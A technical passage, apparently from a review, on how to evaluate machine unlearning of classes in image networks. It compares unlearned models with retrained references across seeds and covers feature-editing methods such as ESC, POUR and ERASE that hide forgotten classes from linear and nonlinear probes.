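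When a whole class is removed, an untouched model is unlikely to pass by accident, since leaving out 5,000 pictures clearly changes the features. But a model can match retraining on one measure and differ from it on another. On CIFAR-100, Habbati and colleagues found that centres computed from five pictures recognised 25.5% of the forgotten class after both SalUn and retraining. A linear probe recognised 92.5% after SalUn and 87.4% after retraining, a difference that the five-picture test alone would have missed.

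The other objection is that every comparison needs a retrained model, and unlearning was meant to avoid retraining. Kim and colleagues can compute their feature measures in 38 seconds, but retraining their ImageNet network took 4,667 minutes, more than three days, compared with 30 minutes for pseudo-labelling. A researcher can retrain once to test a method, but a service that has already retrained its model has no use for the approximate one.

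Jeon and colleagues suggest using another unlearned model as the reference when no retrained one exists, although a score of zero then no longer means that a model matches a retrained one. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring how far an unlearned model's features have moved from the original model's. By that measure, however, the damaged SalUn and gradient-ascent networks would appear most successful.

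The results so far give a service little reason to rely on an unlearning method just because researchers have checked it against retraining on smaller datasets. Kim and colleagues found that random labels and SalUn produced outputs close to a retrained model's on CIFAR-10, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. On ImageNet, the score was 0.12 for random labels and 0.15 for SalUn.

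## How stable the retrained reference is

Because training is random, retraining gives a distribution of models, A(D_r), rather than a single one. Researchers often compare an unlearned model with just one retrained network. Whether this is good enough depends on how much retrained networks differ from one another.

### Ten retrained networks

Yong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times, leaving out the same class each time but changing the random seed. They compared the networks' features by centred kernel alignment, which is 1 when two networks treat the same pictures as similar. On pictures from the forgotten class, the average similarity between two retrained networks was about 0.80, with a reference range of 0.777 to 0.836. On pictures from the retained classes, the range was 0.914 to 0.936.

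It makes sense that retrained networks agree less about the forgotten pictures. The loss forces the retained classes apart in every run but never acts on the forgotten pictures, so their features depend more on the randomness of each run. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes a similar effect in pairs of ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights. Their features agreed more on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures than on altered ones. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) cites a similar result for text, in which copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned with different seeds performed alike on familiar data but very differently on unfamiliar data.

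The ten networks may understate the variation because Yong and colleagues started them from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100. Networks that share starting weights probably end up more alike than networks that start from separate random weights.

### Could an unlearned model pass for a retrained one?

An unlearned model should look like one more member of this population. But the range comes from only ten networks, so its limits are partly luck. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and a single odd network affects nine of them. Yong and colleagues therefore resample whole networks instead of pairs:

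1. Draw networks at random from the ten, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Work out the range of similarities among the pairs in this draw.
3. Check whether the tested model falls outside the range.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and record how often it does.

If the model falls outside at least 95% of the time, the researchers count it as different from a retrained model. At 5% or less they find no difference, and anything in between is inconclusive. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the class, since another measure might still reveal a difference.

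The test covered six measures. Two are the similarities on forgotten and retained pictures. Two compare the direction in which the average feature vector moves from the original model to the unlearned one and from the original to a retrained one. The last two are the parts of the similarity on forgotten pictures that lie along that direction and at right angles to it.

| Model | Own head, retained classes (%) | Similarity, forgotten | Similarity, retained | Measures showing a difference |
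|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.35 | 0.580 | 0.916 | – |
| Another retrained network | 98.74 | 0.800 | 0.926 | 0 of 6 |
| POUR-D | 96.90 | 0.630 | 0.891 | 6 of 6 |
| POUR-P | 98.36 | 0.627 | 0.915 | 4 of 6 |
| SSD | 97.39 | 0.603 | 0.897 | 6 of 6 |
| SCRUB | 98.98 | 0.517 | 0.819 | 6 of 6 |
| Boundary Shrink | 84.27 | 0.443 | 0.750 | 6 of 6 |
| Amnesiac | 97.87 | 0.087 | 0.786 | 6 of 6 |
| UNSIR | 27.55 | 0.017 | 0.044 | 6 of 6 |

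The second row is a positive control, an eleventh retrained network that the researchers kept out of the reference population. It passed on five measures and was inconclusive on the direction of movement for forgotten pictures, where it fell outside the range 18% of the time. Its value on that measure, 0.956, is close to the top of the range (0.934 to 0.960), so it was probably unusually similar to the others rather than unusually different. A single control can't show how often the test would wrongly reject a properly retrained network. Leaving out each of the ten reference networks in turn would give a better estimate.

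All seven unlearning methods fell outside the range for retrained networks, though POUR-P, which only projects the last features, was inconclusive on the two measures for retained pictures. Those measures are less informative because even the original model's similarity on retained pictures (0.916) lies within that range. On forgotten pictures, POUR-D came closest to retraining, but it closed only 0.05 of the 0.22 gap between the original and retrained levels.

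A probe recognised 46% of the forgotten class from SCRUB's features, compared with 45% after retraining. But the features were arranged differently. On forgotten pictures, SCRUB's features were less similar to the retrained networks' features than the original model's were.

The ten reference networks took 3,519 seconds to train on one graphics processor, a little under an hour. Kim and colleagues needed 4,667 minutes to retrain one ImageNet network, so ten would take more than a month at that rate.

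### The original model matters too

Unlearned models also vary, partly because the original models do. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained ResNet-18s with 75 different seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times from every one of them. They used CIFAR-100, with both its 100 classes and its 20 groups as labels. If a researcher averages over I original models, with J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average is

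(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J) / I

where σ²_train is the variance due to the choice of original model and σ²_unlearn is the variance due to randomness in the unlearning. More unlearning runs shrink only the second term. For the method UNSIR, the two variances in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 and 22.9. Ten runs from one original model then leave a standard deviation of 6.4 points, while one run from each of ten original models leaves 2.5. Even endless runs from a single original would not bring it below 6.2.

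SSD, the selective-dampening method of Foster and colleagues, always gives the same result when it starts from the same model, so measuring its variation requires different original models. After Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in the published code, its accuracy on the forgotten class had a standard deviation of about 21 points across original models.

Retrained models usually varied less in this study, but it measured accuracy with the network's own head. That accuracy is almost always 0% on a missing class, so it is a poor measure of how stable the features are.

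### Relearning from five pictures

Another way to look for traces of a class is to measure how long the network takes to relearn it. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) lists relearning time and outputs among the usual comparisons between unlearned and retrained models. Yong and colleagues also gave unlearned networks the five-picture test described earlier and counted the epochs until each one recognised 90% of the class's test pictures.

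| Model | Runs that reached 90% | Epochs needed | Retained-class accuracy at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

As with probes, the retrained networks set the baseline, because they too can learn the class from a few examples. The evidence of incomplete unlearning is therefore that the unlearned networks learn the class faster than the retrained ones, by 9 to 23 epochs for SSD and 28 to 33 for the successful POUR-D runs. *Position* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, similarly says that unlearning shouldn't suppress any ability the reference model has.

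The range of 44 to 48 epochs covers only the seven retrained networks that succeeded. The other three would have needed longer, if they succeeded at all, so the true spread is wider and the typical head start somewhat larger. If SSD networks relearned no faster than retrained ones, the chance of three SSD runs all beating the ten retrained networks would be 1 in 286. This assumes that the three runs are independent. Because SSD is deterministic, three runs from one original model would test the same unlearned network three times.

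SCRUB's four or five epochs of relearning mean little, because by then the network no longer recognised any retained class. It may have labelled every picture an airplane, the forgotten class. Amnesiac never reached 90% during relearning, although a probe on its features recognised 75% of the forgotten class, far more than after retraining. The two tests can easily give different results, because a probe trains a new head on thousands of labelled pictures, while relearning starts from the unlearned head and uses only five.

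### Equal outputs can part after one step

The relearning test suggests that two models can agree now but behave differently once they are trained further. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that a single training step on the head can be enough to make them differ.

Suppose a retrained and an unlearned network both score a picture's features with the weights (1, 0). The retrained network gives a ship and a truck the same features, (1, 0). The unlearned network gives the ship (1, 1) and the truck (1, −1). Both networks then give both pictures a score of 1, so no test of these outputs could tell the networks apart.

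Suppose one step now raises the ship's score by adding half the ship's feature vector to each network's weights. The weights become (1.5, 0) in the retrained network and (1.5, 0.5) in the unlearned one. The truck's score is now 1.5 in the retrained network but stays at 1 in the unlearned one. The ship's score is 1.5 in the retrained network and 2 in the unlearned one.

In general, a step on picture i changes the score of picture j in proportion to the product of their feature vectors, φ(x_i)·φ(x_j). Two models with equal outputs therefore keep agreeing after a step on any picture only if these products match for every pair. Let K be the table of products for one model, and let d_ij be the gap between the two models' scores for picture j after a step on picture i, divided by the size of the step. Then

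Σ d_ij² = Σ (K_ij(retrained) − K_ij(unlearned))²

In the example, every entry of K is 1 for the retrained network. For the unlearned network, K is 2 for each picture with itself and 0 for the ship with the truck. All four entries differ by 1 between the two networks, so both sides equal 4.

Two networks need features with the same geometry to agree, but the features don't have to be identical. For example, rotating all the feature vectors together changes their coordinates but not their inner products. Centred kernel alignment also compares this geometry.

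### Retraining can learn a feature the original never had

Retrained features are not always the original features minus whatever served only the forgotten data, no matter how small the deletion is. Dolgova and colleagues show this with a small artificial dataset. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two clues to it.

The first clue is a shortcut, the number s = c·y, which determines the label in every example, as a blue background might indicate a fish. The other clue is a pattern of two attributes, z₁ and z₂, each +1 or −1. Neither attribute alone predicts the label. In the retain set, the label is +1 if the two are equal and −1 if they differ, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). In the forget set, a share ε of the data, the rule is reversed.

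The attributes are scaled by √ε in the retain set and √(1 − ε) in the forget set. Their product q is therefore εy in the retain set and −(1 − ε)y in the forget set. Averaged over all the data, the product of q and the label is

(1 − ε)·ε − ε·(1 − ε) = 0

With ε = 0.05, the large retain set contributes 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 and the small forget set contributes −0.0475.

The network's score is effectively a·s + b·q, where s is the shortcut and q is the pattern, and training starts with a and b at zero. On the full data, the two groups push b equally in opposite directions, so b stays at zero and the network learns only the shortcut. Without the forget set, nothing cancels the push on b, so it grows. It grows faster as it gets larger because the network builds it from squared terms. In the limit of endless training, the shortcut becomes negligible compared with the pattern. Deleting the forget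 set makes the pattern learnable, even though the shortcut still predicts every remaining label perfectly.

Random-label unlearning ends up somewhere else. If forgotten examples get random labels, the best score for them is zero. Their actual score is (ac − (1 − ε)b)·y, so training settles where ac = (1 − ε)b. The network keeps the shortcut and learns just enough of the pattern to cancel it on the forgotten examples. Dolgova and colleagues measure a feature's strength by its variance over all the data, which is a²c² for the shortcut and 2ε(1 − ε)b² for the pattern. The ratio is therefore

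(1 − ε)²b² / (2ε(1 − ε)b²) = (1 − ε) / (2ε)

For ε = 0.05, the shortcut ends up 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 times as strong as the pattern, while after retraining this ratio tends to zero. For ε = 0.01, the shortcut ends up 49.5 times as strong, so a smaller deletion leaves the unlearned model even more dependent on it. Fine-tuning on the retain set at the same time doesn't change the limit. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained balance, but with a strong shortcut or small starting weights it can take nearly as long as retraining.

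The theorem about retraining describes a limit that a real training run may never approach. If the shortcut's strength c and the starting weights are both 1 and ε is 0.05, the pattern overtakes the shortcut at a training time of about 10³⁰ according to the paper's formulas, or 10³¹ steps at a learning rate of 0.1. If the shortcut is weak (c = 0.1), the pattern is the stronger feature from the start. The forget set also contains both labels, so this isn't class unlearning. The construction proves that deleting data can create a new feature, but it doesn't prove that this happens when ships are removed from CIFAR-10.

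### Twenty classes removed from CIFAR-100

Dolgova and colleagues looked for the same effect in real networks. They chose one class from each of CIFAR-100's 20 groups and trained a small vision transformer 20 times with these classes and 20 times without them. Within each set of runs, they identified the main directions in which the features vary and grouped the directions that recurred across runs. Some features of the original models had no good match in the retrained models, and the mismatch in the other direction was about equally large.

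This supports the idea that retraining adds features as well as removing them. But all the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so a feature found only after retraining could have come from pretraining and been overwritten in the original network by training on the full data.

To see whether the differences matter, the researchers froze each network and trained a new head to recognise 102 kinds of flower. They also measured how much of the retrained feature set was missing on these pictures, where 0 means none was missing. The table gives some results. Influence unlearning estimates the forget set's effect on the weights and tries to reverse it.

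| Model | Missing retrained features | Accuracy on Flowers-102 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.000 | 90.29 |
| Original | 0.049 | 89.71 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.050 | 89.69 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.144 | 84.44 |
| SalUn | 0.134 | 80.40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.139 | 79.62 |
| Random labels | 0.160 | 75.46 |

Accuracy on the flowers was almost 15 points lower after random-label unlearning than after retraining. The unlearning must have damaged features that retraining keeps. Leftover knowledge of the forgotten classes can't explain the gap, because the original model has all of that knowledge and does nearly as well as the retrained one. Some of the damage also showed on CIFAR-100's test pictures, where the random-label models were 5.7 points less accurate than the retrained ones.

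Good transfer doesn't show that a method has unlearned anything. On flowers, influence unlearning did almost as well as retraining, but its models still recognised 100% of the training pictures they were supposed to forget.

The researchers then found that adding the missing retrained features to the SalUn models recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while adding random features did not. The random features were a weak control because they were linear combinations of features the SalUn model already had. A linear head can form such combinations itself, so they give it no new information. Unrelated features from another well-trained network would have been a harder test.

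The same paper provides the clearest evidence against relying on one retrained network. With the pretrained transformers, independently retrained networks were much more similar to a chosen retrained reference than any unlearned model was. With ResNet-56, retrained networks differed far more from one another, and one unlearning method, AMUN, produced a model as similar to the reference as another retrained network was, or slightly more so. A researcher with a single reference could have concluded that AMUN had reproduced retraining, when the reference was a poor guide to what retrained networks have in common.

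### The same data in a different order

The ten networks of Yong and colleagues differ by chance, but models can also differ in their training history. Large language models train in stages, for instance first on general text, then instructions, then refusals of dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether one unlearning procedure can work for models that went through the same stages in different orders. They consider local methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set.

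Yu and colleagues' theorem concerns linear regression with more parameters than the data can determine. Two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders. Each stage fits its own data while staying close to the previous weights, so the models end up with different weights. Both then unlearn the same examples by gradient ascent on the squared error. Yu and colleagues prove that, after enough steps, the gap between the models' predictions grows at least exponentially, so they can't both stay close to the same retrained model.

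A single forgotten example with input 1 and one weight θ shows why. If the target is y, a step of gradient ascent changes θ to

θ + 2η(θ − y)

Two models that start with different weights both subtract the same y, so y cancels when we take the difference between their weights. That difference grows by a factor of 1 + 2η at each step. With η = 0.05, a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.26 after 10 steps and 11.7 after 50.

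The proof assumes that the data come from continuous distributions, that the forgotten examples are linearly independent, and that there are at least as many test examples as forgotten ones. It doesn't cover methods that also use retained data, change the original training or come with formal certificates. Much of the exponential growth also comes from gradient ascent itself, which increases even a single model's error without limit. Practitioners stop long before the error gets that large, so we can infer little from the theorem alone about the effect of a few careful steps.

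Yu and colleagues fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusing unsafe requests. They placed the refusal stage first, second, third or last, then used three local methods to unlearn it from every model. Models with different histories diverged within a few steps, even when their predictions had been nearly identical before unlearning.

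For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if refusals had come first and by only 2.9 if they had come last. Forgetting was slowest for the most recent stage in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. The paper's text mentions one exception, but its table contains two. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama model, the change in math accuracy after gradient ascent differed by up to 24 points between orders. Most of these results come from one run per setting, but four repetitions with a small Qwen model gave error ranges that were narrow in the first steps and then widened.

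None of these experiments included a retrained model. They show that the outcome of local unlearning depends on history, so a method that doesn't account for that history can't guarantee a match with retraining.

The order of the stages is part of the training algorithm A, so the two orders should arguably have different targets, each a model retrained in the same order as the original. Gradient ascent still fails in the linear case with separate targets, because the two retrained models stay a fixed distance apart while the unlearned ones keep separating. The definition still holds, though, since A(D_r) is a well-defined distribution once someone has specified the starting weights, the order of the data and the rest of the training recipe. But a service that doesn't know how its model was trained can't sample from that distribution.

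## Removing the class from the features

Some researchers want class removal to guarantee that nobody can train a new classifier to recognise the forgotten class from the network's features, which retraining does not guarantee. Cai and colleagues explain the need with the example of a service that takes photographs of faces from customers and returns feature vectors. Suppose a woman asks the service to delete her data, and it retrains its network without her pictures. A customer who has photographs of her can still send them in, train a classifier on the features that come back, and use it to find her in new pictures.

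Lee and colleagues argue that people who request deletion expect that the model can no longer use the knowledge and that no attacker can extract it. If the model can still use what it learned from other people to recognise someone, that person notices no difference and can't fully trust the deletion.

Retraining without her photographs does little to protect her, because a face network has to work for people it has never seen and would describe her face almost as well without them. But removing her class from the features would protect her only from this service's network, since the customer could run the same photographs through another company's.

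### Cutting out the class's main directions

Lee and colleagues' method, ESC (Erasing Space Concept), changes no weights. It edits the feature vectors after the extractor has produced them:

1. Run the forgotten class's training pictures through φ and collect the feature vectors in a matrix.
2. Use singular value decomposition to rank directions in feature space by how much of these vectors lies along them.
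3. Drop the first few percent of the directions and keep the rest as the columns of a matrix U.
4. Replace the feature vector φ(x) of every picture, forgotten or retained, with UUᵀφ(x).

For example, suppose dogs lie near (4, 3), so their main direction is (0.8, 0.6). Removing this direction moves them roughly to the origin. Trucks at (4, −3) move to (2.88, −3.84) and keep 96% of their length, while cats at (4, 2) move to (0.48, −0.64) and keep only 18%. The closer a retained class's direction is to that of the forgotten class, the more of its length it loses.

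A variant, ESC-T, is meant to limit this damage. It learns which individual entries of the directions to set to zero, and stops once the head misclassifies the forgotten pictures. The table gives probe accuracy on test pictures when a tenth of the classes are forgotten, with the CIFAR-100 misprint corrected.

| Dataset | Test pictures | Original | Retrained | ESC | ESC-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
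| CIFAR-10 | forgotten | 86.40 | 44.40 | 8.23 | 25.07 |
| CIFAR-10 | retained | 85.96 | 84.38 | 86.56 | 86.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | forgotten | 69.40 | 57.80 | 0.59 | 8.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | retained | 70.54 | 73.10 | 65.74 | 71.86 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | forgotten | 90.50 | 63.30 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | retained | 88.57 | 82.79 | 88.88 | 88.81 |

Both versions lower the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes far below the retrained network's. Accuracy on the retained classes drops mainly on CIFAR-100, where ESC lowers it by about five points.

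Cai and colleagues found ESC much less effective when they used it to make a network forget a single CIFAR-100 class. It scored 52.76 on the harmonic mean described earlier, which implies that their probe still recognised more than half of the forgotten pictures. The two experiments differ in the number of forgotten classes, and probably also in how many directions the researchers removed and how they trained the probe.

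### Tying the head to the class centres

Many unlearning methods turn the head's row for the forgotten class away from that class and leave the features almost unchanged. Gao and colleagues block this shortcut by replacing the head's weights with the class centres:

W = [μ₁, …, μ_K]ᵀ

The class centres are recomputed as the features change, so the classifier's row for frogs has to keep pointing at the features of frog images. The network can then lower the frog score of those images only by moving their features.

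Gao and colleagues combined this head with five existing methods. One of them, UNSIR, first damages what the network has learned about the forgotten class, using noise designed to maximise the network's error, then repairs the network with pictures from the retained classes. The table shows the results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class. For comparison, a probe on the retrained network correctly classifies 77.35% of pictures from the forgotten class and 90.49% of those from the retained classes.

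| Method | Probe, forgotten, usual head | Probe, forgotten, tied head | Own head, forgotten, tied head | Probe, retained, tied head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 | 94.19 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 | 94.26 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 | 92.35 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 | 92.48 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 | 91.63 |

UNSIR with a tied head removes much more of the class than retraining does. A shifted decision boundary can't explain this, because the probe's accuracy over all ten classes is 85.6%, compared with 89.2% for the retrained network. The nearest-centre rule recognises only 9.29% of images from the forgotten class, about the same as guessing.

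The other methods are less convincing. Gao and colleagues write that tied heads consistently bring recovery well below the retrained level, but recovery is above that level in 11 of their 30 combinations of method and setting. Only UNSIR stays below it in all six settings. With random labels, the network's own head still recognises 80.70% of the class it was supposed to forget. A service could hide that by deleting the class's row from the head, but the features would still separate the class.

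### Projecting the class to the origin

Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, start from neural collapse, in which the class centres spread out evenly and the head's rows point at them. Their method POUR-P removes a single direction from every feature vector, that of the forgotten class's row w:

φ′(x) = φ(x) − (w·φ(x) / ‖w‖²) w

The retained centres stay evenly spread after projection. With C classes and centres of length 1, any two centres have an inner product of −1/(C − 1). Projection changes the inner product of two retained centres to −C/(C − 1)² and the squared length of each to C(C − 2)/(C − 1)². Dividing the inner product by the squared length gives a cosine of −1/(C − 2), the same as for C − 1 evenly spread classes.

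The forgotten class lands at the origin, where the old head gives every class the same score if its offsets are equal. Le and colleagues call this complete forgetting, but only the old head loses the ability to identify the class. In the earlier triangle, with frogs at (0, 1), cars at (−0.87, −0.5) and birds at (0.87, −0.5), removing the frog direction puts cars at (−0.87, 0), birds at (0.87, 0) and frogs at (0, 0). The frogs are still separate from the other two classes, so a new nearest-centre rule identifies all of them.

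Probes can also recognise forgotten classes in real networks. On CIFAR-100, Cai and colleagues' probe recognised 75.11% of examples from a single forgotten class after POUR-P, and 77.89% when 20 classes were forgotten. They report 75.50% for retraining on this dataset.

A second version, POUR-D, fine-tunes the extractor on forgotten pictures until its features match the projected ones. Le and colleagues aim for the features of a retrained model, but on forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures, POUR-D raised the similarity to the retrained network only from 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match.

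POUR-P's score can depend heavily on the probe. *SCOPE* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 85.5 for POUR-P on CIFAR-100 with 20 forgotten classes. The ERASE paper (described below), from the same group, reports 34.11 for the same dataset, network and number of classes. The first score implies that a probe recovered roughly 7% of the forgotten pictures, and the second implies 78%.

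The higher recovery is more believable. In SCOPE's experiments, another linear probe, trained only to tell the 20 forgotten classes apart, was 99.9% accurate on POUR-P's features. The classes were therefore still well separated, and the main probe must have missed them. It may have stopped training too early, since SCOPE also ran a separate probe to full convergence. ERASE, by contrast, tuned each probe's settings. Low recovery by one untuned probe is weak evidence that a class has been removed from the features.

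### Moving the class onto retained classes

A forgotten class is easy to find if its features occupy their own region of feature space, even if that region is the origin. Newer methods therefore hide it among the retained classes. Kang's *R-ESC* first makes the forgotten and retained class centres less correlated, then blends each forgotten centre into several retained ones at random.

ERASE, the method of Cai and colleagues, imitates the spread of a retained class as well as its centre. It processes each picture the service receives as follows:

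1. Remove the feature directions that the head ignores, because a probe could find the class there.
2. Check whether the original head assigns the picture to a forgotten class. If it does, choose a retained class at random as the target, and keep this choice if the same picture comes in again.
3. Move the feature vector to the target class, adjusting its distance from the centre to fit the target's spread.
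4. Shift the result along the target's row of W until the head is almost certain of the target.

The third step uses the formula

u = θ + Γ(z − μ)

where z is the picture's feature vector after step 1, μ is the forgotten class's centre, θ is the target's centre, and Γ is a matrix that turns the forgotten class's spread into the target's. With a single feature, Γ is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Suppose dogs have centre 10 and standard deviation 2, and trucks have centre 4 and standard deviation 1. A dog at 13 is 1.5 standard deviations from its centre. ERASE moves it to 4 + 3/2 = 5.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations from the trucks' centre. Moving only the centre would put it at 7, three standard deviations out, where there are hardly any trucks.

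ERASE needs no images of the retained classes. It estimates their centres from the head's rows and two stored averages over all classes, and uses the spread of the forgotten classes as an estimate of theirs. A variant, ERASE-M, instead stores the mean and covariance of every class before any deletion request.

The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-100 after each method, with the forgotten classes first and the retained ones second.

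| Method | 1 class forgotten | 5 classes forgotten | 20 classes forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| POUR-P | 75.11 / 77.62 | 79.60 / 76.64 | 77.89 / 74.65 |
| R-ESC | 7.33 / 77.90 | 10.98 / 75.91 | 1.11 / 69.58 |
| ERASE | 0.00 / 78.57 | 0.00 / 78.42 | 0.06 / 78.07 |

R-ESC does well here but fails in object detection. The next table shows how well a new head recovers five forgotten classes in segmentation and detection, using the same measures as before.

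| Task | Original | Retrained | ESC | POUR-P | R-ESC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC | 67.56 | 42.26 | 11.38 | 66.27 | 9.81 |
| Detection, PASCAL VOC | 63.38 | 40.11 | 50.84 | 62.64 | 55.10 |
| Detection, COCO | 34.08 | 19.72 | 28.02 | 35.13 | 30.34 |

In detection, all three methods leave more of the classes recoverable than retraining does. ERASE brings recovery below 1% in all three rows.

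### Why the centre and the spread must both match

Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how often even the best possible classifier can recognise a forgotten class after such an edit. Let π be the share of its pictures that the edit sends to one retained class, say trucks. Let Q be the distribution of these pictures' edited features and P the distribution of the trucks' own features. If all classes are equally common and the old head assigns every edited picture to its target, then

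recovery ≤ KL(Q‖P) / (π − 1 − ln π)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when Q and P are identical.

The bound holds because the disguised pictures are outnumbered. If dogs spread evenly over 99 retained classes, each class receives one disguised dog for every 99 of its own pictures. Within the truck class, for example, the best classifier should label a picture "dog" only in the region A where the density of the dog distribution Q is more than 99 times that of the truck distribution P. P(A) is therefore at most πQ(A). To recognise half of these dogs, the classifier would need a region that contains half of them but at most 0.5% of the trucks. Such a region exists only if Q and P are very different, and the bound quantifies this.

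With π = 1/99, the denominator is 3.61, so a divergence of 0.1 allows a recovery of at most 2.8%. With nine retained classes, the denominator is 1.31, and the same divergence allows 7.6%. If 90% of the dogs went to one similar class, the denominator would be only 0.005, and the bound would barely limit recovery. Consistent with this, when Cai and colleagues used the head's scores to choose the targets instead of choosing at random, average recovery by a linear probe rose to about 17%, compared with less than 0.1% for the full method.

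For bell-shaped distributions, the divergence is a sum of contributions from the centre and the spread. Along one direction it is

½d² + ½(s² − 1) − ln s

where d is the distance between the centres in standard deviations of P, and s is the standard deviation of Q divided by that of P. If the centres match exactly but Q is 10% too wide, the divergence is only about 0.01. But a CIFAR-100 head can use 100 directions, and the same error in all of them adds up to 0.97, enough for the bound to allow a recovery of 27%.

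Cai and colleagues confirmed that the spread matters by having ERASE move only the centre. A linear probe still recovered almost nothing, but a small neural network recovered more of the forgotten pictures than it did after the full method.

### Nonlinear probes and detectors

A linear probe mainly uses differences between class centres, so an edit can defeat it by changing only the centres. Nonlinear probes can also use differences in spread. Cai and colleagues compared ERASE-M with three other edits. The first, LEACE, gives all classes the same average features, and the second, QLEACE, also gives them the same covariance. The third moves the forgotten class's features into a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all the retained classes together.

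The table gives the percentage of forgotten pictures that each probe recognises, averaged over the researchers' 21 settings. The last column is the AUC of a small neural network used as a detector, and guessing would give 50%.

| Features | Linear probe | Neural-network probe | Detector AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.11 | 82.65 | 96.5 |
| Retrained | 78.44 | 80.94 | 95.7 |
| LEACE | 22.83 | 71.01 | 94.7 |
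| QLEACE | 0.11 | 9.27 | 83.2 |
| Single cloud | 0.13 | 9.10 | 83.4 |
| ERASE-M | 0.04 | 0.09 | 54.1 |

With the single cloud, a linear probe finds almost nothing, but the detector still picks out the forgotten picture 83% of the time when it compares a random forgotten picture with a random retained one. Real features lie in separate clumps, one per class, while a single cloud also fills the gaps between them, so a detector can look for pictures whose features fall in those gaps.

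The AUC is 94.3% after ESC, 95.1% after POUR-P, 89.1% after R-ESC, and 73.8% after a version of ERASE-M that moves only the centre.

ERASE hides the class much less well than ERASE-M. On CIFAR-100, the AUC after ERASE was 80.5% with one forgotten class and 90.4% with 20, close to the 89.8% after retraining with 20 forgotten classes. ERASE-M lowered the AUC to 50.4%. Cai and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a low AUC if it has to predict the retained classes' distributions from the information ERASE uses.

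Recovery can be almost 0% while the AUC is 90%, because recovery depends on how many examples each class has and the AUC doesn't. Suppose a disguised dog lies where the density of the dog distribution is ten times that of the truck distribution. If trucks still outnumber dogs there by about ten to one, a probe over all 100 classes classifies the picture as a truck, but a detector still ranks it high.

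For the woman in the face example, the detector is the more relevant test, because a customer who wants to find one person doesn't need a classifier of a hundred people. If the service has deleted only her, detecting an edited picture identifies her, but if it has deleted 20 people, a detector may reveal only that the picture shows one of them. On CIFAR-100 with 20 forgotten classes, a probe that had to name the class was right 5.8% of the time after ERASE, close to the 5% expected from guessing, compared with 45.7% after R-ESC and 87.2% after POUR-P.

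### The cost to retained classes and new tasks

The features that identify a forgotten class also help with other classes, so removing them can lower the scores on those classes. When Le and colleagues used POUR to remove dogs from a segmentation network, the average score on the retained classes fell from 77.81 to 71.53. Removing cats lowered it by 7.43 points, but removing bicycles lowered it by only 1.38. PASCAL VOC has 19 object classes besides dogs, so the 6.28-point fall after removing dogs is a total loss of at least 119 points. No single class can lose more than 100, so at least two must have gotten worse, most likely other animals.

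In the SCOPE paper, Cai and colleagues work out the lowest possible cost for any method that applies one fixed linear map to every picture. They count two or more classes as deleted when no linear probe can tell them from one another, so the map has to remove every direction in which their centres differ. If the retained features vary equally in all directions, the average squared change in the retained classes' scores is at least

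Σ ρᵢ cos²θᵢ

Each θᵢ is the angle between a direction the map must remove and a direction the retained rows of the head use, and ρᵢ measures how strongly they use it. For example, suppose the centres of cats and dogs differ only along (1, 0), and the retained row for trucks is (3, 4). The row's squared length is 25 and cos²θ is 9/25, so the penalty, ρ cos²θ, is 9. If the row were (0, 5), it would be at right angles to the removed direction and the penalty would be zero.

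The formula predicted the measured cost well on images, faces and voices (R² between 0.93 and 1.00). It doesn't apply when only one class is forgotten, because there is no other forgotten class for it to differ from.

A method can avoid this loss of accuracy on retained classes by editing the features of only some inputs. SCOPE removes the directions mainly from inputs that the original head assigns to a forgotten class. On a dataset of voice recordings with ten forgotten speakers, a probe recognised 92.4% of the retained speakers' test recordings, compared with 80.9% when the same edit was applied to every recording. Recovery of the forgotten speakers was 0.0% in both cases. ERASE checks the head's prediction in the same way, which helps explain why its accuracy on retained classes hardly falls in the CIFAR-100 table, while R-ESC's falls by eight points.

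Accuracy on new tasks is harder to protect, because nobody knows in advance which features those tasks will need. Cai and colleagues tested ERASE and ERASE-M on new people, new ImageNet classes and new three-dimensional shapes, and both kept most of the original accuracy because they preserve differences between pictures. Replacing every moved picture's features with one fixed vector per target would also hide the class, but it did much worse on the new tasks because it gave pictures with the same target identical features.

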